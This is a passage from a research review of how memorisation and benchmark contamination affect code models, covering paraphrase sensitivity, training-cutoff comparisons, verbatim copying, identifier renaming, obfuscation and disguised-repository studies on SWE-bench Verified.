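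Djiré and colleagues applied this to eight open code models and 19 benchmarks. Sensitivity was mostly below 0.4 for writing code from a description, with Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeLlama lowest, but StarCoder reached about 0.8 on APPS, a collection of 10,000 programming problems. Sensitivity was typically 0.4 to 0.7 for writing tests and below 0.3 for summarising code.

Two benchmarks that researchers often suspect of contamination had low values. Defects4J, a set of 854 bugs from Java projects, scored 0.2 to 0.4, while other bug-repair benchmarks scored 0.5 to 0.8. CVEFixes, a set of fixes for publicly reported security flaws, stayed below 0.1 for every model. Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models may have generalised from this data instead of memorising it.

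They also admit that a high value can have a cause other than memorisation. A model that barely understands a kind of problem may solve it in its usual wording but fail on a paraphrase. They explain the high values on one set of bugs this way, because those repairs require understanding more of the surrounding code.

Low sensitivity is ambiguous too. Djiré and colleagues note that a model trained on very many copies of a problem may tolerate small changes to it, which could make the most contaminated benchmarks look clean. A model that does badly on the original question also has little accuracy to lose. In a task like deciding whether code is vulnerable, a model that always gives the same answer would have a sensitivity of zero.

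StarCoder provides a partial check on the method, because its developers disclosed that its training data included APPS and CodeContests, another set of programming problems. The method gave StarCoder a very high value for APPS, far above its values for the other benchmarks, including CodeContests. It therefore detected one of two known exposures, which isn't enough to rule out exposure to Defects4J or CVEFixes.

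### Problems from before and after the training cutoff

Comparing a model's scores on problems from before and after its training cutoff is a more direct test for recall. In *Perish or Flourish?* (2026), GPT-4o's pass@1 fell from 52.0% on the earlier problems to 32.8% on the later ones in Java, and from 35.8% to 21.6% in Scala. Its pass@1 was low on both sets in OCaml and Haskell, which are rarer in training data.

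That is consistent with recall, but the later problems may also have been harder. GPT-4o's score fell by about the same proportion in Scala (40%) as in Java (37%), although far fewer Scala solutions exist to memorize. Either GPT-4o had memorized the idea behind a solution and could write it in either language, or something other than recall caused much of the drop. The stable scores in OCaml and Haskell don't settle this, because a model that solves only the easiest problems may score about the same when the others get harder.

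Zhang and Stadie used forecasting questions to show that such comparisons can mislead. They tested each of five models only on questions whose outcomes became known at least 30 days after its cutoff, so none could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions, probably because they knew more about the period just before their cutoff.

For code, Zhang and Stadie used LiveCodeBench problems from May 2023 to April 2025 and compared those from the 160 days on either side of each model's cutoff. They corrected for changes in difficulty with control models whose cutoffs came after every problem tested. If a model's pass@1 falls by 15 points at its cutoff and the controls' falls by 6 points at the same date, the extra drop is 9 points.

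| Model | Training cutoff | Extra drop, in percentage points | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 9.0 | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 9.5 | Yes |
| GPT-5 mini | May 2024 | 0.5 | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025 version) | July 2024 | 5.1 | No |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | −11.9 | Yes, in the opposite direction |
| Kimi K2 (September 2025 version) | December 2024 | −0.2 | No |

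The results for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are convincing because each model had a significant extra drop at its own cutoff and at none of the five other dates tested. About 9 points is therefore a reasonable estimate of how much recall raised their scores on recent contest problems.

The newer models don't show the same pattern. But the result for GPT-5 casts doubt on the method, because training on a problem should not make a model 12 points worse at it. Zhang and Stadie conclude that the controls had improved more than GPT-5 on later problems, so the correction failed. An error of that size could hide a 9-point effect or produce a false one. The intervals for GPT-5 mini and Kimi K2 also extend to about 7 points, so they don't rule out a modest amount of recall.

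The lack of a drop doesn't rule out contamination either. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o4-mini rewrite 400 LiveCodeBench problems so that the same algorithms still solved them. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done clearly worse on original problems from after their cutoffs than on older ones, but they no longer did so on the rewritten problems, even though rewriting a problem doesn't remove the original from the training data. This suggests that the advantage on older problems depended on their wording, and that a benchmark of rewritten problems can appear uncontaminated when it isn't.

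Results for models released in late 2025 are mixed. *InteractBench* (2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on contest problems in which a program must request information as it runs. Average scores changed gradually as the researchers removed older problems year by year, but averaging over all the remaining years hides sudden drops. If accuracy were 60% in each of two years and 40% in each of the next two, the averages would be 50%, 47%, 40% and 40%.

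*Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on repairing real Linux kernel crashes from before and after the model's January 2025 cutoff. Gemini's rate of resolving crashes was 6.85% higher for the older ones, and its rate of producing nearly the same fix as the human developers was 22.73% higher. If the older fixes were in the training data, they seem to have affected how Gemini wrote its repairs more than whether the repairs worked.

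Such comparisons are becoming harder to make. *Beyond Passing Tests* notes that the newest models have cutoffs as late as June 2026, which leaves only a few months of problems they can't have trained on. Some developers, including DeepSeek and Qwen, state no cutoff.

### Copying training code word for word

The newest measurements of copying come from *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents write whole programs. The researchers gave 13 models a specification and an empty folder, without internet access, for each of 186 tasks based on public GitHub repositories. They then calculated the share of runs of 12 consecutive tokens in the agent's code that also occurred in the original repository.

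| Model | Tasks solved | Highest overlap on any task | Tasks with over 50% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.7% | 98% | 25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.3% | 98% | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.2% | 14% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.9% | 98% | 24 |
| Kimi K3 | 42.3% | 95% | 4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 36.7% | 31% | 0 |

Some models evidently reproduced almost an entire repository from memory. But eight of the 13 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the third-highest score, never exceeded 50% overlap on any task. So a model can do very well on this benchmark without copying text.

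Copying also didn't help much. Claude Opus 5 solved 9.6 percentage points more of its high-overlap tasks than of its other tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 5.3 points more, and Claude Fable 5 solved 0.6 points fewer. Even if copying caused the whole difference for Opus 5, it would have added only about 1.3 points to the overall score, because just 25 of the 186 tasks had high overlap. With so few tasks, even the 9.6-point difference could be chance. The high-overlap repositories may also have been harder than average, in which case these figures understate how much copying helped.

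A model can also reproduce the logic of its training code in rewritten form. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues tested four open models for this in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026). The largest was the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3. They chose training functions with distinctive logic, such as fixed values for particular cities, and gave each model the first line of each function and the code before it. A coding agent then ran the original and the model's version on about ten inputs. The two versions counted as equivalent if their results matched on at least 80% of the inputs.

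Meeus and colleagues gave the same prompts to a similar model that had trained less on those functions, usually an earlier version of the model being tested. If that model also produced the function, they attributed the match to general ability or earlier exposure. On one set of Python functions, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reproduced 1.6% almost word for word, while the earlier version reproduced 1.2%. Comparing the two models function by function, they attributed 0.5% to the additional training.

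Across all models and languages, 0.3–1.0% of functions were near-copies that only the more exposed model produced. Another 0.3–3.4% behaved like the original but had clearly different text. The prompts contained the exact code before each function, which should make recall easier than in normal use. The more exposed models had also trained on other code in the meantime, so some matches may reflect greater skill rather than memory.

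The two kinds of recall had different sources. Python functions that the larger Olmo 3 reproduced almost word for word had an average of 4.8 near-copies in the training data searched, against 0.2 for functions it didn't reproduce. Those it reproduced in different words had few near-copies but an average of 83 semantic duplicates, against 14 for functions it didn't reproduce. A model that writes a new version of a function after training on 83 versions of the same logic has memorised something, but has also learned what those versions have in common.

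## What happens when wording, names and layout change but meaning does not

Programming tasks can be disguised like the planning puzzles described earlier. Researchers rename a program's variables or reword a task without changing the right answer, then check whether a model's accuracy falls. It usually does on single functions and short programs. Djiré and colleagues treated a sudden fall as a sign of memorisation. But few edits change only a program's appearance, so a fall can also have causes unrelated to the training data.

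### One function with three sets of names

The three functions below do exactly the same thing. The first has its original names, the second has neutral names, and the third has misleading ones.

```python
def count_below(prices, limit):
    count = 0
    for price in prices:
        if price < limit:
            count += 1
    return count

def f(a, b):
    c = 0
    for d in a:
        if d < b:
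            c += 1
    return c

def sum_below(prices, limit):
    total = 0
    for price in prices:
        if price < limit:
            total += 1
    return total
```

Given the list `[3, 8, 5]` and the limit 6, each function returns 2.

Neutral names remove information. Nothing in the second version shows that the numbers are prices, so a model that can't say what the function is for has not necessarily failed. But the code alone determines the function's output, so a model that predicts the output less accurately with neutral names was probably using the original names as a shortcut.

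Misleading names add false information. A reader who trusts the name `sum_below` would answer 8, the sum of 3 and 5. That answer is wrong if the task is to predict the output, but if the task is to finish or repair the function, `total += 1` looks like a bug, and in a real project it probably would be one. Names are usually good evidence of what a function should do, so it is sensible to give them some weight.

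Other edits are close to superficial for almost any task. Examples include adding a blank line, writing `limit > price` instead of `price < limit`, or changing `count_below` to `countBelow`. A large drop in performance after one of these edits would be much harder to justify.

Comparing different kinds of names also helps to separate two of the views. If models do worse because the text is unlike their training data, the strangest-looking names should do the most harm, whether or not they mislead. If models mainly follow cues in their context, misleading names should do more harm than meaningless ones.

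### Early tests and the worst-case score

*ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) applied more than 30 kinds of edit to HumanEval and MBPP tasks. Some reworded the description or added typos, some renamed functions, and others changed half-written code that the model had to complete, for example by turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop or adding a loop that never runs.

They scored models by the worst case. A model gets credit for a problem only if it solves all of $s$ edited versions. With one attempt per version, this gives

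$$\text{robust pass}_s@1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\,\prod_{j=1}^{s} c_{ij}$$

where $N$ is the number of problems and $c_{ij}$ is 1 if the program written for version $j$ of problem $i$ passes all its tests, and 0 otherwise. *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2025) later used the same measure for translating programs from C to Rust.

Robust pass can be lower than pass@1 even when rewording has no effect. A model with an independent 90% chance of solving each of five versions will solve all five only 59% of the time. Five attempts at the unedited problem could produce the same drop, since a model's answers vary from run to run. A gap between pass@1 and robust pass therefore shows sensitivity to wording only if it's larger than the gap from repeating the original prompt.

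Faulty edits have a similar effect. Human annotators judged that over 90% of the edited prompts in *ReCode* kept their meaning. But even if only 5% of edits changed the meaning, about 23% of problems would have at least one faulty version among five. In one published example, replacing words with synonyms turns a request about words in a string into one about words "in a chain".

The models in that study, such as CodeGen and InCoder, are long obsolete. They were most sensitive to changes in half-written code, and larger models did better in the worst case.

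*The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023), by Miceli-Barone and others, reported the opposite trend with size. It tested whether models notice when a Python program swaps two names, with a line such as `len, print = print, len`. After that line, `len` prints and `print` measures length. The models did not recognise such swaps, and larger ones failed more badly. The swap changes the program's meaning, and therefore which code is correct. Correct code after the swap looks wrong by every normal convention, so the result belongs with McCoy and colleagues' findings on improbable outputs.

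*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) changed the keywords of the programming language. On programs written by people, median accuracy fell by 19 percentage points when keywords swapped roles and by 32 when obscure keywords replaced the usual ones. The obscure keywords did more harm even though only the swapped ones are misleading. The three best models had only 14 to 32 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

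### Programs without their names

*When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could describe programs and predict their output after the names in the code were changed. The programs were contest solutions from LiveCodeBench and Python classes from ClassEval. A class groups functions, called methods, that work on shared data.

In the first experiment, four models described each program before and after renaming. GPT-4o scored every description from 0 to 100, using a reference description. Before renaming, all four models scored between 86 and 88 on whole classes. The table shows the change in points after renaming.

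| Model | Whole class (ClassEval) | Single method (ClassEval) | Contest solution (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −28.6 | −21.3 | −3.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | −15.1 | −6.3 | −5.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | −11.0 | −4.3 | −5.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −19.8 | −7.9 | +0.7 |

Lost information probably explains most of the large drops for whole classes. Names in ClassEval typically have about eight characters, against two in the contest solutions, so removing them loses more information. GPT-4o identified one class as the game Minesweeper when it had the original names. Without them, it accurately described updates to a grid and its neighbouring cells, line by line, but did not identify the game. A programmer who knows Minesweeper might still have recognised it from the rules, so part of the drop may reflect a real weakness in the model.

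Predicting a program's output is the better test, because names don't affect the output. Le, Pham and colleagues kept 37 of the more complex ClassEval programs and 96 LiveCodeBench solutions, ran each model five times, and tested four ways of renaming. The table gives the average change in accuracy across the four models, in percentage points.

| Renaming | Example | ClassEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
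| Neutral | `var1`, `method2` | −3.7 | −7.0 |
| Look-alike | Strings of characters that are hard to tell apart | −9.3 | −14.1 |
| Terms from another field | `glucagon_d6` | −1.8 | −9.4 |
| Misleading | `compute_max` for a function that adds | −4.0 | −3.2 |

Look-alike names did the most harm in six of the eight combinations of model and dataset. They lowered Llama 4 Maverick's score from 80.2% to 56.4% on LiveCodeBench and DeepSeek V3's from 90.0% to 69.3% on ClassEval. Misleading names did the least harm on average. As with the obscure keywords, strange text lowered scores more than false text did. This fits better with the view that unfamiliarity is the problem than with the view that models follow whatever cues they are given.

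But look-alike names also make the task harder, because several nearly identical strings are difficult to keep apart, for people as well as models. Neutral names avoid this problem, so the drops of 3.7 and 7.0 points are better estimates of how much the models relied on names. The ClassEval figure is uncertain because it is based on only 37 programs, each worth 2.7 points.

Neutral names did more harm on LiveCodeBench, which is odd because the original names there contain less information. Models could be recalling the problems from training. Contest problems and their sample outputs are public, and a function name like `makeSmallestPalindrome` may be enough to identify one.

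To test for recall, the researchers gave the programs new inputs whose correct outputs differed from the published ones, then counted how often a model gave the published output. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o gave the published output 13 times with the original names, 5 times with look-alike names and 2 times with misleading ones. For Llama 4 Maverick, the counts were 9, 5 and 3.

Recall is a better explanation than carelessness for why a model gives the old output. A model could make the same error by overlooking the changed part of the input, but renaming made the models less accurate, so careless errors should have become more common after it. Instead, these errors became rarer.

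Recall doesn't explain everything. DeepSeek V3 never gave an old output on LiveCodeBench, yet look-alike names still lowered its accuracy there from 99.3% to 91.8%. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) suggests that models also have trouble finding the relevant lines in altered code. It uses an analysis of the program to direct a model's attention to the parts connected with the answer. On 320 cases of obfuscated code (code rewritten to be hard to read), the steered model predicted 74.6% of outputs correctly, compared with 73.8% for the unsteered model on the original code. With this help, the model could evidently follow the altered programs.

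### Reworded tasks

Rewording a task description is riskier than renaming variables, because nobody can prove that two English descriptions mean the same thing. In *Chain-of-Code Collapse*, Roh, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to rewrite 100 LiveCodeBench problems in several ways. They then used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rate, from 1 to 10, how well each rewrite preserved the original logic.

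In the best-known result, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell 68 percentage points, from 92% to 24%, on medium-difficulty problems with "distracting constraints". According to the paper, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score changed by less than 5% on all tasks. The table shows changes on the medium problems for four of the edits.

| Edit | Preservation score | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
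| Told as a story | 8.89 | −58 | −2 |
| Told as a game | 8.01 | −62 | −6 |
| Changed examples | 6.71 | −58 | −14 |
| Distracting constraints | 3.82 | −68 | −2 |

The distracting constraints should not count as a meaning-preserving edit. The researchers intended them to be irrelevant, but by the study's own rating they changed the tasks a lot. One example in the paper is a statement that the input is a palindrome, which reads the same in both directions. If the task is to reverse a string, a model given that statement could correctly return the string unchanged, but it would then fail the original tests.

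Claude's score also fell by 58 points when the problems became stories, and this drop is harder to dismiss because that rewrite best preserved the original problems. In one failure on a task with a new subject, Claude correctly restated that at least one item in every group of three had to reach a threshold, then wrote code that raised every item to it. Oddly, though, Claude lost about 60 points under every edit, while weaker models lost far less and sometimes gained. Something specific to how the researchers ran Claude on the rewritten problems could explain this.

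The published numbers are also inconsistent. One table puts Claude's overall accuracy with distracting constraints at 47.9%, but another lists 36.4% on easy problems, 24.0% on medium ones and 11.8% on hard ones, which makes 26% overall. The claim that Gemini changed by less than 5% is also wrong, since its score fell by 14 points on medium problems with changed examples and by 15 on easy problems with distracting constraints. Gemini was clearly much more stable than Claude in this experiment, but the reported sizes of the changes are unreliable.

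Another set of rewrites reversed the goal, for example by asking for the largest possible number of leftover characters instead of the smallest. In many of these cases the tests still checked for the original answer, so they rewarded the reliance on familiar problems that they should have detected. On one task, Gemini ignored the new instruction, solved the original problem and passed. On another, Llama followed the new instruction correctly and returned 9, but failed because the test required 21.

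### Descriptions that leave something out

Accuracy should drop when an edit removes information the programmer needs. *When Prompts Go Wrong* (Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to make HumanEval and MBPP descriptions incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory. Five researchers reviewed the results and corrected any that lacked the intended flaw or seemed unnatural. For example, the incomplete version of a task to find the volume of a triangular prism left out the word "triangular".

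| Model | Original | Incomplete | Ambiguous | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.8% | 45.1% | 34.8% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.0% | 61.1% | 56.1% | 8.5% |
| CodeLlama-34B | 50.0% | 29.3% | 26.8% | 4.9% |

These HumanEval scores are weak evidence of whether the models can program, because even a perfect programmer given a contradictory description would have to guess which part the tests checked. It would be better to ask the user, but the models were poor at noticing the flaws. When they had to sort descriptions into clear and unclear ones, even the best model's answers had a correlation of only about 0.5 with the correct labels.

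A high score on incomplete descriptions can be more suspicious than a low one, because a model that still passes has either guessed the missing detail or remembered the problem. The same applies to the underspecified SWE-bench tasks.

### People and models on obfuscated code

If people also do worse on altered code, a drop in models' performance doesn't show that models lack some form of understanding that people have. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) compared seven small models with 50 computer science students from an earlier study. Both groups predicted the output of 20 Python and JavaScript functions, each with fewer than 15 lines.

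Each function came in five versions. Besides neutral and misleading names, the researchers used control-flow flattening, which cuts a program into pieces and adds code to run them in the right order. The last version combined flattening with neutral names. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| | Original | Neutral names | Misleading names | Flattened | Flattened, neutral names |
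|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 40 | 39 | 38 | 34 | 31 |
| Most experienced students | 40 | 44 | 56 | 40 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64 | 64 | 52 | 57 | 56 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45 | 44 | 34 | 38 | 33 |

Neutral names made almost no difference to the students as a whole or to the two best models. Flattening lowered accuracy for all of them. From the original to the last version, accuracy fell by 9 points for the students and by 8 and 12 for the models, so models are not alone in doing worse on obfuscated code. *More Context, Mixed Results* (2026) also found that structure matters more than some other cues. Its models had to recover the meaning of names in obfuscated programs. Encrypting the text strings lowered their scores by less than a point, while rewriting the control flow lowered them more.

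Misleading names did hurt the models more than the students, lowering the two best models' accuracy by 11 to 12 points and the students' by only 2. Most of the DeepSeek model's loss came in JavaScript, where its accuracy fell from 58% to 38%. In Python it fell from 70% to 65%.

The most experienced students did better with misleading names than with the original ones. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen suggest that experts rely more on a program's structure than on its names. That may be true, but these students appear to have given 15 correct answers out of 27 with misleading names and 17 out of 42 with the original ones, and a difference that large could easily be chance. They were also undergraduates who had rated their own experience.

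The reasoning models in the study also tended to fail on the same items as the students, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.47 between model and student accuracy. Models without reasoning training showed almost no correlation. The low scores of the other five models, which never exceeded 24%, should be read with caution because they are averages over 21 prompts, including one that limited answers to 50 tokens. When the prompt included a worked example and an instruction to go through the code line by line, one of the weakest models rose from 0% to 65% on the original functions. None of the seven models had more than 8 billion parameters, so the comparison does not directly test leading models.

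### Writing tests for edited programs

*Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (Haroon, Khan and Gulzar, 2026) studied stronger models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model wrote tests for short Java and Python programs. The researchers kept only the programs that passed all of a model's tests, made small edits to them and had the model write new tests from scratch. Some edits, such as adding an empty `else` block, preserved the program's behaviour, while others changed it.

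| | Original | Behaviour preserved | Behaviour changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that passed | 100% | 79% | 67% |
| Lines of code the tests ran | 79% | 74% | 67% |
| Branches the tests ran | 76% | 69% | 61% |

Much of the fall from 100% to 79% may come from how the researchers chose the programs, rather than from harmless edits confusing the models. Claude 4.6 Sonnet had to try 180 Java programs to get 100 with fully passing tests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had to try 2,155 Python programs. A model that succeeds on one program in 22 has probably had some luck with the ones it gets right, and would often fail on a second attempt at the same unchanged program. Haroon and colleagues don't report a second attempt, so it is unclear how much of the 21-point fall the edits caused.

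The paper's own failure analysis adds to the doubt. After edits that changed behaviour, the models wrote 119,163 tests, of which 23,977 failed. At least 99% of the failed tests checked for the original program's behaviour, so at most 240, or about one in 500 of all the tests, failed for another reason. Harmless edits seem unlikely to make models write wrong expectations a hundred times as often. Tests that couldn't run at all may account for much of the difference, and the selection had removed such cases from the baseline.

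Some of the "harmless" edits also mattered for writing tests. One added an unused parameter to a function, which doesn't change the function's result but does change how a test has to call it. This edit reduced the number of tests more than any other in this group, from about 13 per program to 8. Other edits added misleading names or comments.

The comparison between the two kinds of edit is more reliable, because the same selection applied to both. In one example, an edit made a program ignore the last of its inputs. GPT-5.2, which was supposed to test the edited code, gave it ten different strings. It followed the usual convention and expected a count of ten, although the code it was shown would count nine. The researchers attribute such errors to patterns learned in training, but the model may instead have inferred that the programmer had made a mistake, as a human tester would probably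 suspect.

### The newest models

None of the studies of single functions and short programs described here report results for a leading model released in the second half of 2026, so we don't know how such models respond to these edits. Two studies of more recent models on related tasks suggest which factors might matter.

Guzmán Lorenzo (2026), in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 JavaScript programs with misleading names, such as `attraction` for a force that pushes objects apart. Claude corrected the names when the code was readable, but when asked to make obfuscated code readable, it kept the wrong names in all 13 runs with the basic prompt. Yet in 15 of 17 runs that kept a wrong name, Claude's comments described the operation correctly.

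Telling Claude to check the names against the mathematics made no difference. When asked to write a fresh implementation instead, it kept the wrong names in at most one run in five. Claude apparently understood the code but treated restoring it as a kind of translation, where keeping the existing names was reasonable. The study was small, covering only two programs, and its single author also scored the comments. It still shows that a wrong name in a model's output is weak evidence that the model misread the program.

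Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, tested agents based on GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and four other models. The agents had to find a security flaw in a whole project and produce an input that triggered it, which is a very different task from writing a short function. The researchers made artificial edits to the code, such as renaming variables and adding code that never runs, and natural edits that copied changes programmers often make, such as moving repeated lines into a separate function.

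Natural edits lowered the six agents' average success rate from 32.8% to 20.4%. The success rate of the agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 63.3% to 49.7% after artificial edits and to 36.8% after natural ones. Unlike Haroon and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues chose their tasks before measuring success on the unedited projects, so lucky first attempts can't explain the drop.

Those results fit poorly with the view that accuracy rises as the input gets closer to the training data. The natural edits came from patterns in real projects and should look more familiar than the artificial ones, yet they did more harm. In one case, a routine change moved two related function calls into separate files, and the agent no longer connected them. Telling the agent which edit the researchers had made restored 25.9 percentage points of success after artificial edits but only 3.5 after natural ones. An agent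 can undo a strange-looking edit once it knows what to look for, but it still has to find related lines that are far apart.

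## What happens when a whole repository is disguised

Django has been public for two decades, so every current code model has almost certainly trained on it. If somebody renames everything in Django and a coding agent then fixes fewer of its bugs, the agent may have lost the advantage of knowing the project, or the new names may make the project harder for anyone to work on. The size of the drop doesn't show which explanation is right.

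### Comparing old problems with new ones

Researchers can separate the two by making the same edit to held-out problems. If the edit makes the work harder, accuracy should fall on those problems too. If it only removes familiarity, accuracy should fall on the old problems alone. With $a$ for accuracy on the original versions and $b$ for accuracy on the edited ones,

$$\text{familiarity effect} = (a_{\text{old}} - b_{\text{old}}) - (a_{\text{new}} - b_{\text{new}})$$

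Suppose an edit lowers accuracy from 70% to 58% on old problems and from 40% to 36% on new ones. This formula attributes 4 of the 12 points lost on the old problems to added difficulty and 8 to lost familiarity. But the drop on the new problems is a tenth of the original accuracy. A proportional drop on the old problems would be 7 points, leaving 5 for familiarity. The two calculations agree only when accuracy before the edit is about the same on old and new problems, and it is usually lower on the new ones.

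De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, made this comparison for bugs in single Java functions. They replaced names with synonyms and made small structural edits, such as turning `a > b` into `b < a`. The old bugs came from Defects4J and the newer ones from GitBug-Java, which collects bugs from January to October 2023. Each model made ten attempts at every bug before and after the edits. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, for bugs the model had fixed at least once in their original form.

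| Model | Defects4J | GitBug-Java |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −4.9 (409 bugs) | +0.3 (37 bugs) |
| GPT-4o | −4.0 (349 bugs) | +1.8 (17 bugs) |
| GPT-4o-mini | −5.8 (279 bugs) | −8.7 (15 bugs) |

The two stronger models did worse only on the older bugs, as one would expect if the disguise had made familiar code unfamiliar. GPT-4o-mini did worse on both sets. None of the changes on GitBug-Java was statistically significant, which is unsurprising with so few bugs. The newer bugs weren't strictly unseen, because the models' training cutoffs were in October and November 2023, according to the study. The models may have trained on fewer copies of those bugs.

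De Koning and colleagues also measured how well four open models predicted the original code. The edits harmed repairs most in the files the models predicted best, which again suggests that the edits made familiar code less familiar. For three of the four models, though, the harm increased again in the files they predicted worst. Edits may therefore hurt in two ways, by disrupting a model's recall of familiar code and by making code it already predicted poorly even harder to process.

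### What models remember about SWE-bench Verified

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, extended the comparison to whole projects. They began with a recall test, motivated by OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified. Experts divided each problem description into pieces, ordered from broad to specific. They gave a model the task's ID and the first few pieces, then added more in each round. The model couldn't see the project's code, the reference fix or the tests. After every round, the experts checked whether the model had produced correct details that weren't in its prompt.

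For every model, the experts found such details on more than 65% of the problems. On more than 18%, the details included the content of the fix or its tests.

The 65% figure probably overstates what the models remember, because it counts naming the right file as recall, and models can often guess the right file. The 76% and 53% figures given earlier for this task come from *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025). When the description contained no file path or import statement, OpenAI's o3 named the right file for 70% of SWE-bench Verified problems, 50% of more recent problems from the same projects and 47% of problems from other popular projects.

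The 18% figure is harder to explain by guessing. Liang and colleagues found a similar sign of recall when they deleted the functions that a fix had changed and asked models to write them again. On SWE-bench Verified, 35% of the five-token sequences in Claude Opus 4's versions matched the reference code, compared with 18% on more recent problems from the same projects.

### How SchrodingerRepo disguises a project

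The system that Chen and colleagues built, SchrodingerRepo, can change four things about a problem:

1. the wording of the problem description
2. the names of the project's own folders, files, classes, functions and variables
3. the order of functions and classes within a file
4. the way the code near the bug is written

The second change, the most elaborate, replaces the names that the project defines, but not those that belong to Python or outside libraries. The system splits the names into words, picks a substitute for each word, and uses it throughout the project. `QuerySet`, Django's class for database queries, becomes `LedgerSuite`, and `Query` becomes `Ledger` in every other name that contains it.

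This renaming is reversible, and the original names stay in the real files. A translator between the agent and the project replaces the names in any file the agent opens. When the agent searches for `LedgerSuite`, the translator searches for `QuerySet` instead and disguises the results. Renaming can't break the program because the program itself doesn't change, though a translation error could still confuse the agent.

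The third and fourth changes do alter the files. For the third, the system works out which definitions in a file depend on others, then puts them in a random order that respects those dependencies. For the fourth, a separate agent rewrites the code near the bug so that it does the same thing in a different way. The researchers kept an altered project only if the tests that had passed before still passed and the tests for the bug still failed. They limited both changes to files or code that the reference fix touches, because altering and checking whole projects would have cost too much.

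For the first change, one language model rewrote the problem description, another checked that nothing important was missing, and an engineer reviewed the result. Reviewers also inspected 100 random examples of each kind of change.

These checks are good evidence that the disguised program behaves like the original, but not that it is equally easy to understand. Some substitutes keep much of the original meaning, such as `render_FOO_label` for `get_FOO_display`. Others, such as `LedgerSuite`, are misleading, like some of the names used in short programs. *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (2026) reports that people have trouble with such names too. The disguise could therefore lower a model's score even if the model had never trained on the project.

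### Results on SWE-bench Verified

The table shows pass@1 for each change alone and for all four together. The results for disguised projects are averages over three versions with different random substitutes and orderings.

| Model | Original | Reworded description | New names | New order | Rewritten code | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 43.0% | 43.4% | 36.2% |
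| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 43.4% | 44.6% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 72.0% | 70.0% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | – | – | – | – | 42.3% |

The full disguise lowered pass@1 by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. Gemini had the largest drop, but Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 problems with the strongest signs of recall, where one would expect a large drop if recall were the cause. Testing Gemini on the other 200 problems would have shown whether its drop was smaller where there was less to recall.

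Renaming alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, which accounted for all of DeepSeek's drop and most of GPT-5.1's. Reordering and rewriting lowered scores by 0.8 to 3.4 points, and the smaller of these drops could be due to chance. When *SWE-Touch* (2026) ran nine models on SWE-bench Verified three times each, each model's score had a standard deviation of 0.8 to 3.5 points across runs.

Rewording the problem description had no effect on two models and lowered the third's score by 2 points. This looks inconsistent with the result of Zhang and colleagues, who rewrote contest problems and found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o no longer did better on the older ones. This may be because a contest problem consists of little more than its statement, so rewording it hides almost everything a model could recognise. An agent working on a bug in Django can still recognise Django from the first file it opens,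 however the bug report is worded.

These results are weak evidence about the strongest models. Three of the four models were small or fast versions, and GPT-5.1's score is suspiciously low. *RepoMirage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 65% for the older GPT-5 with the same agent software, so GPT-5.1 may have been running with little or no reasoning. By comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 85% of the problems in *SWE-Touch*.

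### More searching for the same fix

The disguise also made the agents take more actions per problem. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 20 instead of 11, and DeepSeek averaged 100 instead of 46. More than 80% of the extra actions were exploration, which included listing folders, searching, reading files and running small pieces of code to see what they did. Relatively few were editing or testing. Agents also explore a lot on ordinary problems, so this figure would be more informative alongside the usual share of exploration.

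One reason may be that code search depends heavily on names. *CLARC* (2026) tested models that find code matching a description, and all of them did much worse when neutral or random names replaced the original ones.

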